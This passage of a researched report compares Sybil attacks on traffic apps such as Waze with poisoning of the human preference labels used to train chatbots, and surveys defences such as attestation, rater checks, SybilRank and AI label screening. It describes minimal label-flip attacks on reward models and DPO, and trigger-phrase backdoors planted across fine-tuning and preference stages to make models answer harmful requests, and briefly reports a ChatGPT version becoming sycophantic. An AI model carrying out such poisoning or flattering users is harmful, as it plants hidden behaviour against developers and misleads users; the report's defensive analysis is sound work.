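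Their method treats a reward model as describing each answer with a list of numbers, called features. Training then decides how much weight to give each feature. For each comparison, take the features of the first answer and subtract those of the second. The matrix Φ has one column of these differences for each comparison. Let θ_O be the list of original labels, with 1 where the annotator preferred the first answer and 0 where the annotator preferred the second. Let θ_A be the labels after the existing attack, and let ζ be the changes that the cheaper attack would make. The problem is to

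minimise ‖ζ‖, subject to Φζ = Φ(θ_A − θ_O) and 0 ≤ θ_O + ζ ≤ 1

Here ‖ζ‖ is the total size of the label changes, which the attacker tries to minimise. The condition on Φ ensures that the smaller attack produces the same reward model as the original attack. The other condition keeps every label between 0 and 1. The solution may include fractions, which the researchers round to actual labels.

This takes fewer flips because, if the features are fixed, labels affect the trained reward model only through their combined effect on the features. Suppose annotators preferred the first answer in comparisons A, B and C, and the feature differences for C equal the sum of those for A and B. Flipping C alone then has the same effect as flipping both A and B. Such overlaps become common when there are many more comparisons than features.

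Kusaka and colleagues tested their method on an attack that flipped 5% of the labels to make models write longer answers. On a dataset of 160,800 comparisons, the method needed 20% to 30% fewer flips, depending on the model. On a dataset of 73,907, it needed 8% to 13% fewer. It did not reduce the number of flips on a small dataset with more features than training comparisons.

The attack that used fewer flips was sometimes weaker. For the smallest model on the largest dataset, it made answers 27% longer instead of 55%. The method also assumes the attacker can see every comparison and its label and knows the features, which an ordinary annotator would not. It still needed roughly 5,600 to 6,400 flips on the largest dataset, far more than the 100 false ratings in the MIT news test. Making all answers longer is a much broader change than promoting one false headline, although these tests did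 not look for the smallest attack with any effect.

In May 2026, Yang and colleagues studied a harder version of the problem, in which the attacker does not start with a working attack. The attacker must find the smallest set of flips in a fixed dataset that would make DPO produce a target model.

The solution depends on the gradient, a list of numbers that describes how the training data as a whole would change a given model. Training stops when the gradient is zero, because the changes from the individual labels then cancel out. To make training stop at the target model, the attacker has to flip labels so that the gradient there becomes zero.

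Yang and colleagues proved that, for a simplified kind of model, the effect of each flipped label stays the same throughout training. If it kept changing, the attack would be very hard to plan. Suppose the model gives probability p to the choice that the annotator recorded. That label pushes the model towards the recorded choice with a strength proportional to 1 − p. If somebody flips the label, it pushes the other way with a strength proportional to p. The total change is (1 − p) + p = 1, whatever the value of p, so each flip always contributes the same amount in the same direction.

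The attacker can therefore work out every flip's contribution in advance. Let V be a matrix with one column for each comparison, showing what flipping it would contribute. Let g† be the gradient of the unaltered data at the target model, and let x be a list with 1 for each label to flip and 0 for each label to leave alone. The problem is to

minimise the number of 1s in x, subject to Vx = −g†

The attacker needs to find the smallest set of flips whose contributions together exactly cancel the existing gradient. There may be a huge number of combinations to check, so Yang and colleagues developed two faster methods. One uses the mathematics of lattices, which are regular grids of points. The other repeatedly picks the flip whose direction best matches what is left to cancel.

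The researchers secretly chose seven labels to flip among 50 real comparisons from a public dataset and calculated the target those flips would produce. When they tested both methods, each found exactly the right seven out of about 100 million possible combinations, and the faster one took about a seventh of a millisecond. The researchers then trained a model on the altered labels and compared its answer probabilities with those of two other models. The distance was 0.224 from a model trained on the original labels, but only 0.012 from the target.

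The same mathematics can rule out some attacks. One flip can change the gradient by at most 2β, where β is a constant that the developer sets in DPO. An attacker therefore needs at least ‖g†‖/(2β) flips, where ‖g†‖ is the size of the gradient the attacker must cancel. If the formula gives 12 and the attacker can flip only 10 labels, the attack cannot reach that target exactly. A smaller β weakens each flip, so the attacker needs more of them.

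These results apply to models whose features stay fixed while training adjusts the weights. Training a real language model also changes its features, so the effect of a flip would normally change too. The researchers knew that a solution existed in their test because they had planted it. If an attacker picked a target freely, there might be no set of flips that could reach it.

### Poisoning more than one stage of training

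Companies usually train a chatbot in several stages, often with data from different suppliers. A security test that poisons only one stage can miss attacks that work by poisoning several. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) studies this problem.

The researchers first used supervised fine-tuning to teach models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They poisoned some of the examples by adding a trigger phrase after the harmful request and replacing the refusal with a harmful answer. The models then went through preference tuning, where poisoned labels favoured the harmful answer whenever the same phrase appeared.

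Poisoning only the fine-tuning examples seemed to fail. With 2% of the refusal examples poisoned, the backdoor worked on over 90% of triggered requests before preference tuning, but clean preference tuning reduced that rate to almost zero. A company that tested only the final model would conclude that the attack had not worked.

The combined attack, however, made the model comply with every triggered request in tests with DPO. It poisoned 0.5% of the refusal examples and 1% of the preference labels. Poisoning 1.5% of the preference labels alone succeeded 92.8% of the time. Sanderson and colleagues describe the attacks' budgets as equal, but the percentages refer to different datasets. There were 4,500 refusal examples, so 0.5% is about 22. The preference dataset was several times larger, so the combined attack used fewer poisoned examples in total.

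The attack's success also depended on how the poisoning was divided between the two stages. Poisoning 2% of the refusal examples but only 0.5% of the preference labels lowered the success rate to 60.8%. With DPO, the later stage had more influence on the final model, and the earlier poisoning mainly reduced the number of poisoned labels the later attack needed.

When the researchers used a reward model and reinforcement learning instead of DPO, each attack failed almost completely on its own, even with 5% of the reward model's labels poisoned. Together, the attacks worked on the larger models but not on the smallest, which had 1.7 billion parameters. A plausible explanation is that the earlier examples teach the model to write harmful answers after the trigger, and the poisoned reward model then scores those answers highly, so reinforcement learning doesn't train the model to stop giving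 them.

This may help explain why Rando and Tramèr succeeded with about 5% of the labels while Sanderson and colleagues failed with the same share. For simplicity, Rando and Tramèr also included their poisoned data in the earlier fine-tuning stage. They say the attack works even if that stage is clean, so other differences between the experiments may have mattered too.

A combined attack needs little access if one supplier provides data for both stages. Two separate attackers would add less to each other's attacks. When Sanderson and colleagues gave each stage its own trigger phrase, the phrase from the preference stage had a strong effect with DPO and the earlier one had a weak effect. The attackers had to use the same phrase in both stages to get the full benefit of working together.

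Developers can also reward a model using a program that checks answers automatically, which leaves no preference labels for an attacker to falsify. The attacks described here matter where developers still train models on human judgement.

### Real attacks on feedback

There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of anyone maliciously poisoning the preference labels of a deployed language model. The closest real examples involve spam filters, which also learn from users pressing a button. Securelist, a website run by the security company Kaspersky, describes spam groups that marked large amounts of spam as "not spam" to mislead Google's classifier. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) also lists the abuse of feedback systems among the attacks observed in real use.

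Spammers have a reason to do this because every message that gets past the filter could earn them money. They can also test the attack by sending themselves a message. Somebody poisoning a chatbot might have to wait months for the next version and would not know whether the company had used their ratings.

Users have also manipulated a chatbot through what they wrote to it in conversation, rather than through preference labels. Microsoft released the chatbot, called Tay, on Twitter in 2016, and eCampusOntario's *Why Are We Concerned About Poisoning Attacks?* recounts how malicious users corrupted its learning within 24 hours. The episode shows that people will organise to mislead a system that learns from them, even for no obvious profit.

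The OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026) reports a more recent case, in which members of a Reddit group planted invented news stories on the web and DuckDuckGo's AI search feature repeated one of them as fact. The OECD's summary, which is AI-generated, attributes the error partly to poisoned training data. But a search feature can also repeat a false page it has just found, without any change to the model, so this case is weak evidence about any kind of training.

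However, user feedback has also changed a commercial chatbot without an attacker. Hillel and colleagues illustrate the risks of learning from feedback with OpenAI's 2025 account of a version of ChatGPT that became sycophantic, meaning too eager to agree with and flatter its users. This did not require false feedback, because many people sincerely liked the flattering answers.

A deliberate attack would be harder to recognise. Only the AI company can see who rated what, and a deliberately false thumbs up looks the same as a mistaken one. If a chatbot began to give a wrong answer about one firm's shares, outsiders could not easily tell whether the cause was poisoned feedback, a false web page or an ordinary error.

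## Can a single report be checked?

To check a report, a company needs to compare it with something the sender does not control. For a probe, that could be the road layout, the mobile network, the phone's hardware or a roadside sensor. A preference label is harder to check because it records an opinion, sometimes about an answer that nobody else has seen.

### Could a car have moved like that?

The simplest check on a probe is whether a vehicle could have covered the distance between its reported positions. *A Location Validation Technique to Mitigate GPS Spoofing Attacks* (2024) proposes this for a fleet of electric vehicles. For each pair of successive reports, the software calculates

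E = d / d_max

where d is the distance the vehicle appears to have travelled and d_max is the furthest it could have gone in that time. If E is greater than 1, the software treats the position as false. For example, a car that reports positions 2 km apart within 20 seconds would have to be driving at 360 km/h. If the fastest possible speed is 180 km/h, E is 2.

Software can also check a vehicle's reported path. In a scheme from *A Robust Framework for Sybil Attack Detection in Vehicular Ad Hoc Networks* (2026), vehicles submit their recorded positions to roadside radio units. Each unit calculates the share of positions that lie on the road between it and the previous unit. If the share is below 90%, the unit flags the record as probably falsified. The 10% margin allows for ordinary GPS errors.

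These checks catch careless fakes, such as cars that jump across a city or drive through buildings. They do little against false jams, because a slow car on a real road has a low E and a believable path. The Technion students' software already placed its invented positions along a chosen route.

The students' bots made one impossible movement, a jump back to the start of the route whenever they reached the end. This jump might still have passed a distance check, because Wang and colleagues found that Waze's app sent its position only every two minutes. A car at 120 km/h covers 4 km in that time, and Waze's recommended route through the campus was only 1.5 km long.

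A company could also look for accounts that behave like software, for example by all starting at once or moving in the same way. Ben Sinai and colleagues point out that it could do this with its own data, without paying a phone network for help. But they expected this check to fail against a skilled attacker who imitated human drivers.

### Is there a real phone in the right place?

Confirming a phone number by text message shows that somebody could receive a message at that number once. Ben Sinai and colleagues recommended this check to Waze in 2014. At the time, Waze made users solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to stop software) to delete an account but not to create one. They suggested that Waze could still accept reports from unconfirmed users but give those reports much less weight. Wang and colleagues were less hopeful about confirming numbers, because attackers can use disposable numbers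 or online services that receive texts for them. Attackers can also pay people to solve CAPTCHAs.

The check the Technion team preferred compares a phone's GPS position with the location of the mobile antenna carrying its connection. To fake a jam in Berlin, an attacker would then need SIM cards and equipment near the target road, not just a computer in another country. The company could reduce the cost by checking phones at random times instead of continuously.

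The two teams disagreed about how practical this would be. Ben Sinai and colleagues thought it would be fairly simple, though phone networks might charge for the information. Wang and colleagues argued that confirming locations through antennas or Wi-Fi stations would require many operators to cooperate and change their equipment. They also rejected tamper-proof location hardware inside phones, which would be expensive and work only if every phone had it. Even a working antenna check would show only roughly where a phone was. The phones in Weckert's handcart would have passed it because their reported locations were real.

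Wang and colleagues also considered three ways to recognise individual devices or their connections:

- **Device identifiers.** Every phone has an identification number called an IMEI, which could show whether two accounts are using the same phone. But attackers can copy real numbers from public databases or generate new ones.
- **Motion sensors.** Tiny manufacturing flaws make each phone's sensors slightly different, which gives the phone a kind of fingerprint. The method becomes much less accurate with large numbers of phones, such as 100,000, and a map service has millions.
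- **Network addresses.** A company can check whether a report came through a mobile network and whether many accounts share one address. This would have exposed the Technion bots, which used only a few addresses. An attacker can get around it by paying for mobile data connections.

Wang and colleagues concluded that attackers who fully control the phone, or the software imitating it, can forge the data that these checks rely on. App attestation tries to solve this by getting evidence from parts of the phone that are harder to alter. *AttestLens* (MacDonald and Herwig, 2026) describes Google's version, Play Integrity. Software on the phone collects evidence about the app and the device and sends it to Google. Google returns a signed message stating whether the request came from an unaltered app on a certified device, and the app's own server can check this message.

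Attestation would make both Waze attacks harder, because the Technion team's emulators were not certified devices and Wang and colleagues' small programs did not run the app. An attacker who could not forge the signed message would need a real phone for each fake car.

It does not prove that the phone's position is true, however. A genuine app on a genuine phone will report a false position if somebody nearby is imitating GPS signals. *Extending Layered Attestation into ARM Application Run-Times* (2026) also reports that current systems from Apple and Google check the app's code when it loads but not while it runs. An attacker may therefore be able to change what the app does after it has passed the check.

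Few apps use attestation anyway. MacDonald and Herwig searched 125,421 Android apps, including banking, government and gaming apps, and found that about 90% contained no reference to Play Integrity or its predecessor. Among apps with at least a million downloads, the figure was 87%.

### What Waze changed

Wang and colleagues began trying to warn Waze before first writing up their work in November 2014. By October 2015, the app sent users' positions only while they were driving, which cut location data by a factor of nearly ten. According to Waze's documentation, this was to save energy.

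In April 2016, the news site Fusion covered the research. Waze responded the next day and soon released a version of the app that encoded its messages so that people could no longer read them. The researchers recognised the encoding as a standard Google format, decoded the new messages within a day and found that their attack still worked.

Waze's product manager contacted the team in May 2016, and they began working together. Waze then required users to confirm a phone number before they could see identifying information about drivers nearby. The researchers got past this check with a temporary text-message service. At their suggestion, Waze also stopped revealing account creation times, which could be used to recognise the same driver on different days.

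Most of these changes protected users' privacy. The team had shown that fake cars could secretly follow individual drivers, and Waze reduced what an attacker could learn. None of the changes the researchers describe tested whether a reported position or speed was true. Waze may have added other defences without announcing them, but there is little published evidence that faking a traffic jam became harder.

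### Comparing the map with the road

Independent road sensors provide the strongest check because they measure traffic without using the map's probes. A study for the Eastern Transportation Coalition, a partnership of 19 US states and the District of Columbia, shows how closely genuine probe data can match sensor readings. TomTom (2024), which supplied data to two of the five companies in the study, published the coalition's report with its own summary.

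The study took place on a busy motorway in Atlanta in December 2023. Bluetooth sensors at each end of a stretch of road detected devices in passing vehicles. When the same device appeared at both ends, the time between the two detections gave the vehicle's speed. The researchers averaged these speeds over five-minute periods and compared the averages with the speeds each company had reported.

| Real speed | Average error of the five companies |
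|---|---|
| Below 30 mph | 2.1 to 3.4 mph |
| 30 to 45 mph | 2.6 to 3.7 mph |
| 45 to 60 mph | 4.1 to 4.6 mph |
| Above 60 mph | 2.7 to 3.4 mph |
| All speeds | 2.9 to 3.5 mph |

The coalition's contracts allow an average error of 5 mph, and a false jam would normally produce a much larger error. Waze's threshold for congestion on a 65 mph road was 40 mph, so if traffic was really moving at the limit, the map speed in a false jam would be wrong by more than 25 mph.

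Timing can also help tell false jams from real ones. The two companies whose delivery times the researchers could verify reported real slowdowns, on average, 1.1 and 2.4 minutes after the sensors did. If the map shows a jam and the sensors still show normal speeds several minutes later, the jam is probably false.

The sensors can be wrong too. The researchers planned to use 18 stretches of road but dropped five because they could not install one sensor and some of the data was corrupted. A company that automatically trusted the sensors would sometimes remove real jams from its map.

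The bigger problem is coverage. Sensors such as the loop detectors described in the *Hybrid Traffic Data Collection Roadmap* are fixed in the road surface, so they cover only the roads where they are installed. Quiet roads are less likely to have them than busy ones such as the Atlanta motorway, which carries about 128,000 vehicles a day. Quiet roads are also easy to attack, and Wang and colleagues needed only one virtual car to fake a jam on those they tested.

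### Testing the people who rate answers

Developers who pay annotators can mix in questions they already know the answers to, or attention checks such as an instruction to choose the second answer whatever it contains. Both catch people who click without reading, since someone choosing at random would get all of ten two-way questions right only once in 1,024 attempts on average.

An attacker who reads carefully can pass every test and lie only about the subject of the attack. To catch someone promoting false news about a share index, for example, the developer would need a test question on that subject, but would not know in advance which subject the attacker had chosen.

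These tests may also miss annotators who let an AI model do their work. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted errors in good answers and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to choose between the original and the altered version. It chose the original 96.6% to 99.4% of the time, depending on the type of error. An annotator who copied its choices would do very well on test questions of this kind.

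*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers about paying members of the public to write text. Of these, 44% had seen signs of AI use in their data. Nearly all of those researchers had expected it, but half had been unsure what precautions to take. The 44% figure does not measure how much of the data AI produced.

The researchers most often detected AI use from a distinctive writing style or an unusually fast response. A preference label is only a click, so of these two signs only response time applies. Nobody can read and compare two long answers in three seconds, so a label given that fast is suspect. But an attacker can wait before clicking, just as a fake car can keep to a believable speed.

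Ordinary chatbot users are even harder to test. They write their own prompts, and a developer cannot easily insert a test question into a private conversation. They may rate an answer immediately or after checking it for an hour, and even a quick thumbs up may be sincere.

### Do other raters agree?

Waze drivers can check some of each other's reports. Wang and colleagues found that a false accident disappeared from the map after two users in a row said it was not there. An attacker could keep it on the map by using another fake car to thank whoever reported it.

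Similarly, a developer can show the same pair of answers to several annotators and look for people who often disagree with the rest. This works best when the question has a clear answer. For *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), researchers recruited 165 people online to classify texts from 14 published studies. They disabled copying and pasting and used several checks for bots and poor-quality work. Even so, these workers agreed less with the human coders than AI models did.

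The workers also disagreed with each other more on ambiguous texts. A developer who removed every unusual label would therefore lose many honest ones, especially on difficult questions. The problem is worse for preference labels, since two honest people can want different things from the same answer.

A simple agreement score can also rank annotators who copy their answers above careful ones. If two annotators copy every choice from the same AI model, they will agree on 100% of the comparisons, while two careful annotators might agree on only 75% of them.

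In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) propose a way around this. The developer first gets an AI model to label the comparisons, then measures how closely two annotators' answers are related after accounting for the AI's choices. For example, among the comparisons where the AI chose the first answer, annotators who copied it will also have chosen the first answer every time, so one person's choices can't help predict the other's. Careful annotators will sometimes reject the AI's choice on the same comparisons because they noticed the same mistakes, so their answers will still be related.

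This method does not require known answers, and Zhang and colleagues found that it could detect low-effort cheating in real datasets. But it might reward annotators who agreed to promote the same falsehood, because their answers would also be related in a way that the AI's choices did not explain.

Comparing raters also requires more than one person to judge the same thing. Several cars may cross a road segment in the same minute, but a chatbot often writes an answer for a single user. In the attack that Hillel and colleagues studied, the attacker would normally be the only person to see and rate the false statement.

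### Asking an expert to check

An expert can catch some false labels that other annotators miss, but checking a small sample is unlikely to stop a small attack. The false-news attack by Hillel and colleagues worked with only 100 poisoned examples among about 10,000. If an expert checked 200 of those examples at random, the chance of missing every poisoned one would be 0.99^200, or about 13%. If the same 100 were among a million examples, the chance of finding at least one by checking 200 would be about 2%.

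Finding one or two errors in the feedback would not necessarily reveal the attack, since honest annotators also make mistakes. The developer would have to notice that the errors shared a subject or came from the same account.

Experts also find checking difficult. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had an experienced annotator and a specialist in code and mathematics check whether their AI system had correctly judged revised answers. The annotators lacked the knowledge to assess 16 of the 110 samples with planted errors. The researchers also asked people to choose the better of two complete answers, but found this too hard to do at scale because the answers were long, the important differences were often small, and the subjects varied widely.

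### Can another AI model screen the labels?

A developer could use an AI model to judge each comparison and reject labels that differ from the model's judgment. A model can check far more labels than an expert could. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, AI models agreed with human coders about as often as the coders agreed with each other, which gives some support for this approach.

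The September 2026 study by Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggests that this would remove some of the most useful feedback. The researchers took an AI model's answers to 500 difficult questions, mostly about programming and mathematics, and used another model to plant errors in those answers. In one example, a command to delete inactive accounts from a database became a command to delete every account.

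A model then tried to improve each faulty answer, once with simulated user feedback explaining the problem and once without feedback. The experiment used a large model, Gemini 3 Flash, and a small one, Qwen3-8B. The researchers repeated it with 1,000 examples of user feedback from real conversations.

| Model and data | Problem fixed without feedback | Problem fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Large model, planted errors | 86.3% | 95.6% |
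| Small model, planted errors | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Large model, real conversations | 70% | 89% |
| Small model, real conversations | 26% | 53% |

In a smaller test, the models were told only that an answer was wrong, which is roughly the information a thumbs down gives. Even this raised the large model's success rate from 86.3% to 89.7% and the small model's from 49.2% to 59.5%.

The researchers then took the cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro which revision was better. For the large model's answers, Gemini chose the corrected revision in only 54.6% of the cases with planted errors and 34% of those from real conversations. In the rest, it chose the revision that was still wrong or rated the two equal.

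The same judge almost always recognised planted errors when it compared an altered answer with the original, but here the errors were ones the large model had failed to fix by itself. Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that models have trouble recognising a correction they could not have made themselves. The judge did much better on the small model's answers, choosing the right one in 80.9% of the cases with planted errors, because many problems that were hard for the small model were easy for the judge. The judge also tended to favour changes in style over corrections to the content.

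The 34% result from real conversations is weaker evidence than the 54.6% result for planted errors, because another AI model decided which revisions had fixed the problem. When people checked a sample of those decisions, agreement was only 0.24 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. For planted errors, it was 0.81.

The study tested written feedback and revised answers but did not try to filter preference labels. If the same weakness affects screening, a model would approve labels that match its own answers and reject some that correct its mistakes. It can confuse an honest correction with a poisoned label because both contradict its answers. A stronger judge would help, but a developer training its best model may not have one.

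Screening could still catch obvious attacks. A filter could look for unusual instructions, such as the prompts in which Hillel and colleagues told the model to choose at random. A developer could also give the screening model access to reliable records. If a user rewards a claim that a share index fell 9% yesterday, the model could then check the closing prices, even if it didn't already know them.

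### Letting a program check the answer

For some tasks, developers don't need preference labels because a program can check the model's output. It can compare a maths answer with the correct one, or run code against a set of tests. Sanderson and colleagues describe how this works in a training method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same prompt, a program scores them, and training favours those that scored better than the rest of the group.

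The protection against false labels comes from the checking program, so a developer who used GRPO with a reward model trained on people's choices would be vulnerable to them again. Sanderson and colleagues also cite an attack on a version of GRPO in which untrusted participants' computers generated the answers. The test questions and correct answers need protection too, because an attacker who could change them could still corrupt the training.

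A program checks only what somebody has told it to check. The insecure code that Hillel and colleagues taught a model to write could pass every test of whether it fetched the right data. The developer would need a separate test to detect that it skipped the certificate check.

Many common uses of chatbots have no such test. A program cannot reliably decide whether a condolence letter is kind, how cautious medical advice should be, whether an explanation suits a beginner, or when a model should refuse a borderline request. Developers still need human judgement for these tasks, so they also need some way to deal with false labels.

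### Which checks transfer?

Checks on the sender's phone or account are the easiest to carry over from traffic maps to human feedback. A developer can require raters to confirm a phone number, or it can use attestation in its app. Either would make it harder to create large numbers of fake raters, but neither would stop a real person with a real phone from giving a false rating.

A traffic service can check a car's reported movement against the limits set by roads and physics. Checking how long a rater spends on an answer is only a weak equivalent, because almost any pattern of preferences is possible. Test questions and comparisons with other raters help find careless annotators, but they are much less likely to catch someone who lies about one subject.

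The comparison with road sensors carries over to human feedback only where an independent answer exists, such as a maths solution, a test result or a closing price. Developers should use that answer directly when they can, because it is more reliable than a rater's opinion. For matters of tone, judgement or taste, none of these checks can reliably tell a false label from an honest but unusual one.

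## Can fake accounts be detected or made too costly?

A skilled attacker can make every fake car or fake rater look ordinary, so checking reports one at a time will miss some fakes. A company can also examine how accounts are connected, or make each account so expensive that running hundreds isn't worthwhile. Wang and colleagues proposed examining connections to defend Waze. They accepted that somebody with one phone could still lie, but wanted to stop that person from controlling 1,000 cars.

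### Using meetings between phones as evidence

One proposed defence relies on the fact that a Sybil, a fake device simulated in software, can't be physically near anyone. Real drivers' phones pass close to each other all the time. If Waze could confirm some of these encounters, Sybils would stand out because they would have almost no confirmed encounters with honest drivers.

GPS positions cannot confirm a meeting because an attacker can invent them, and Wang and colleagues judged Bluetooth's range of under 10 metres too short for cars. They used Wi-Fi instead:

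1. Waze's server picks two phones that report being within about 80 metres of each other.
2. The server tells the first phone to turn on its Wi-Fi hotspot and gives it a random string of characters to use as the hotspot's name.
3. The second phone scans for nearby networks and sends the name it finds to the server.
4. If the name is right, the server records a co-location edge, which is an authenticated record that the two devices were once near each other.

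The name changes over time, so an attacker can't guess it or reuse an old one.

The researchers tested this with two Android phones in separate cars. On a highway at about 65 mph, the second phone picked up the name 98% of the time when the cars were less than 80 metres apart, but less than 10% of the time beyond 140 metres. A scan took a second or two, and each phone would need to scan only occasionally because Waze could treat a confirmed meeting as valid for months.

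Over time, the edges form a graph in which each account is a node and each edge is weighted by the number of times the two phones have met. An attacker who controls 1,000 Sybils can create any number of edges among them, but an edge to an honest driver, called an attack edge, requires a real phone near that driver.

### Spreading trust through the graph

Wang and colleagues used the SybilRank algorithm to find the Sybils. Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues introduced it for social networks in 2012, in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*. The algorithm starts from a few trusted nodes, which for Waze would be public Wi-Fi networks at known places, such as hotels. A phone that connects through one of these networks and reports a matching GPS position gets an edge to it.

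At the start, the trusted nodes share all the trust equally and every other node has none. In each round, every node passes all its trust to its neighbours in equal parts, and its new trust is the total it receives from them:

T_i(v) = Σ T_(i−1)(u) / deg(u)

Here T_i(v) is the trust of node v after i rounds, the sum covers every neighbour u of v, and deg(u) is the number of edges u has. In Wang and colleagues' version, a node gives more trust to neighbours it has met more often. If w(u,v) is the weight of the edge between u and v, and W(u) is the total weight of u's edges, the update becomes

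T_i(v) = Σ T_(i−1)(u) × w(u,v) / W(u)

A node's share of the trust equals the chance that a random walk is at that node. The walk starts at a trusted node and moves to a random neighbour at each step. If there are few attack edges, a short walk from an honest area rarely crosses into the Sybils' part of the graph. A long walk eventually gets there, so SybilRank stops early. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of accounts, and a network of 10,000 accounts needs about a dozen.

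The algorithm then divides each node's trust by its number of edges, because well-connected nodes receive more trust wherever they are in the graph. The accounts with the lowest resulting scores are the most suspicious.

Cao and colleagues give an example with five honest users, four Sybils and one attack edge. They divide 648 units of trust between two of the honest users and score each account by its trust divided by its number of edges. After four rounds, the honest user with the attack edge has 90 units and three edges, so it scores 30, the lowest honest score. The Sybil at the other end of the attack edge has 54 units and three edges, so it scores 18, and the other Sybils score only 5 or 6. After more than 50 rounds, all nine accounts would score 27 and the ranking would be useless.

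Cao and colleagues ran SybilRank on Tuenti, a Spanish social network with 11 million users, and inspected the accounts with the lowest scores. Almost all of the lowest 50,000 were fake, as were about 90% of the lowest 200,000. Only about 5% of the accounts that Tuenti inspected after user complaints were fake.

### A simulated test with 10,000 drivers

The evidence for using SybilRank on meetings between phones comes from simulation. Wang and colleagues knew of no public dataset that recorded enough people's movements, and thought collecting the data from Waze would raise privacy problems. They therefore generated a synthetic graph of 10,000 honest users, in which a few people met many others and most met only a few.

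They added 1,000 Sybils, chose 10 trusted nodes at random and repeated each test 50 times. They measured the results by AUC, which here is the chance that SybilRank scores a randomly chosen Sybil below a randomly chosen honest user. An AUC of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

If the attacker used one real phone to meet honest drivers and linked all the other Sybils to that phone's account, the AUC stayed above 0.983, even with 50,000 attack edges. This was because any trust that reached the other Sybils had to pass through that one account. To bring the AUC down to 0.5, the attacker had to spread the attack edges over about 500 accounts. Wang and colleagues inferred that the attacker would need to drive around with at least 500 real phones.

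That estimate may be too optimistic. One phone that picks up a hotspot's name could send it over the internet to hundreds of Sybils, which could each claim to Waze that they had detected it. The server could make this harder by asking several of those accounts to turn on hotspots at once, since a phone normally runs only one hotspot.

SybilRank was a little less accurate with smaller groups of Sybils, with an AUC of 0.99 for a group of 100, 0.95 for 50 and 0.90 for 20. This matters on quiet roads, where one fake car can create a jam. People who drive on quiet roads also meet few other drivers, so a real graph might make some of them look like Sybils. Wang and colleagues suggest giving less weight to reports from accounts with no edges until those accounts have made a trip and met somebody, which would be better than blocking them.

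The defence would not have stopped Weckert's handcart, because its 99 phones were real and could have formed edges with phones in passing cars. Wang and colleagues told Waze about the idea, but their 2018 paper does not describe the company using it.

### Looking for cars that follow the same path

A newer method looks for fake cars that travel together. *A Robust Framework for Sybil Attack Detection in Vehicular Ad Hoc Networks*, from June 2026, considers an attacker who sends messages under several identities from a real car. These identities all appear to follow roughly the same path as the car.

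The method uses the Fréchet distance to measure how similar two paths are. If a person walks one path and a dog walks the other, and neither turns back, the Fréchet distance is the length of the shortest lead that would let both finish. The method also accounts for time, so two cars that use the same road an hour apart do not count as close.

A clustering algorithm called DBSCAN then groups paths that are closer together than a threshold. The method sets this threshold by sorting the paths' distances to their nearest neighbours and finding where the distances start to rise sharply. Two similar paths are enough to form a group. The system treats every vehicle in a group as suspect, including the attacker's real car, and every vehicle outside a group as honest.

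The researchers tested the method in simulation on a map of Dhaka, the capital of Bangladesh. Between 10% and 20% of the vehicles were malicious, and each of these created 1 to 10 Sybils. In sparse traffic, the method detected up to about 99% of the malicious and fake vehicles. In dense traffic, it detected 94% to 95%, while an older method detected 97% to 98%. However, the new method wrongly flagged only 1% to 2% of honest vehicles, compared with 4% to 5% for the older method. The researchers had also tuned the older method for each test.

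The system relies on trusted radio units beside the road and a government authority that registers vehicles, and a phone app has neither. It would also be less useful against the attacks on Waze, because software can give each fake car a different route. On a service that tracks phones, it could mistake the passengers on a bus for Sybils.

Being near another phone can therefore count for or against an account. Two phones that pass each other briefly are probably both real, but 99 phones that stay together for an hour could all be in one handcart.

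### What could replace a physical meeting?

People who rate AI answers usually work alone, so a developer cannot build a graph of who has met whom. The developer needs other evidence that is easy for one person to provide once but hard for an attacker to provide hundreds of times.

#### Vouching

A developer could ask existing raters to vouch for new ones and then run SybilRank on the resulting graph. Results from Tuenti suggest this could catch large groups of cheap fakes. Cao and colleagues also proved that, if the links between honest users and fakes are random and the honest network is well connected, the number of fakes that rank above honest users grows at most in proportion to the number of those links times the logarithm of the number of accounts. One careless rater who vouched for a fake would therefore let in only a limited number of other fakes.

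The weakness is that people can be persuaded to vouch for strangers. *Íntegro* (2017), which proposes a different way to detect fakes, notes that attackers can befriend many real users with simple social tricks, so the assumption of few attack edges fails. Wang and colleagues mention attractive profile photos as one such trick. They preferred Wi-Fi checks partly because these run in the background, so drivers have no chance to be fooled.

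Vouching would also show the developer who knows whom, and it could exclude honest people who don't know any other raters.

#### Identity documents

A company can make accounts harder to create by asking for a passport and a photo of the user's face, but people sell ways around these checks. *Web fraud enters a new age* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that criminals sell complete synthetic identities that can pass identity checks for as little as $200. *The Confessions of an AI Fraud Kingpin* (Cox, 2026) describes OnlyFake, a website that let anyone produce realistic fake identity documents with AI.

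Another way to pass the check is to pay a real person to do it. *Паспортный контроль Claude породил странный бизнес* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian-language report, describes how passport checks for Anthropic's chatbot Claude created a trade in synthetic documents and in people who pose as account owners. These were ordinary users' accounts, and they could also be used to send feedback.

Collecting documents and face scans creates a serious privacy risk, partly because people can't change their faces after a data theft as they can a password. Mercor, a company that hires people to provide feedback for AI training, faced at least seven class-action lawsuits after a data breach in 2026. *USA: AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices and contractors' data handling* (Bindley, 2026) reports that the breach allegedly exposed recorded job interviews, facial biometric data and screenshots of workers'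 computers.

Identity checks may also face legal challenges in Europe. In October 2026, the privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI, whose Outlier platform hires people to train AI models. An AI-written summary published by Hetzscholdt (2026), *On 27 October 2026 privacy group noyb filed five GDPR complaints*, lists invasive biometric checks among the allegations but states that the claim of unlawful biometric processing needs further investigation.

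#### Personhood credentials

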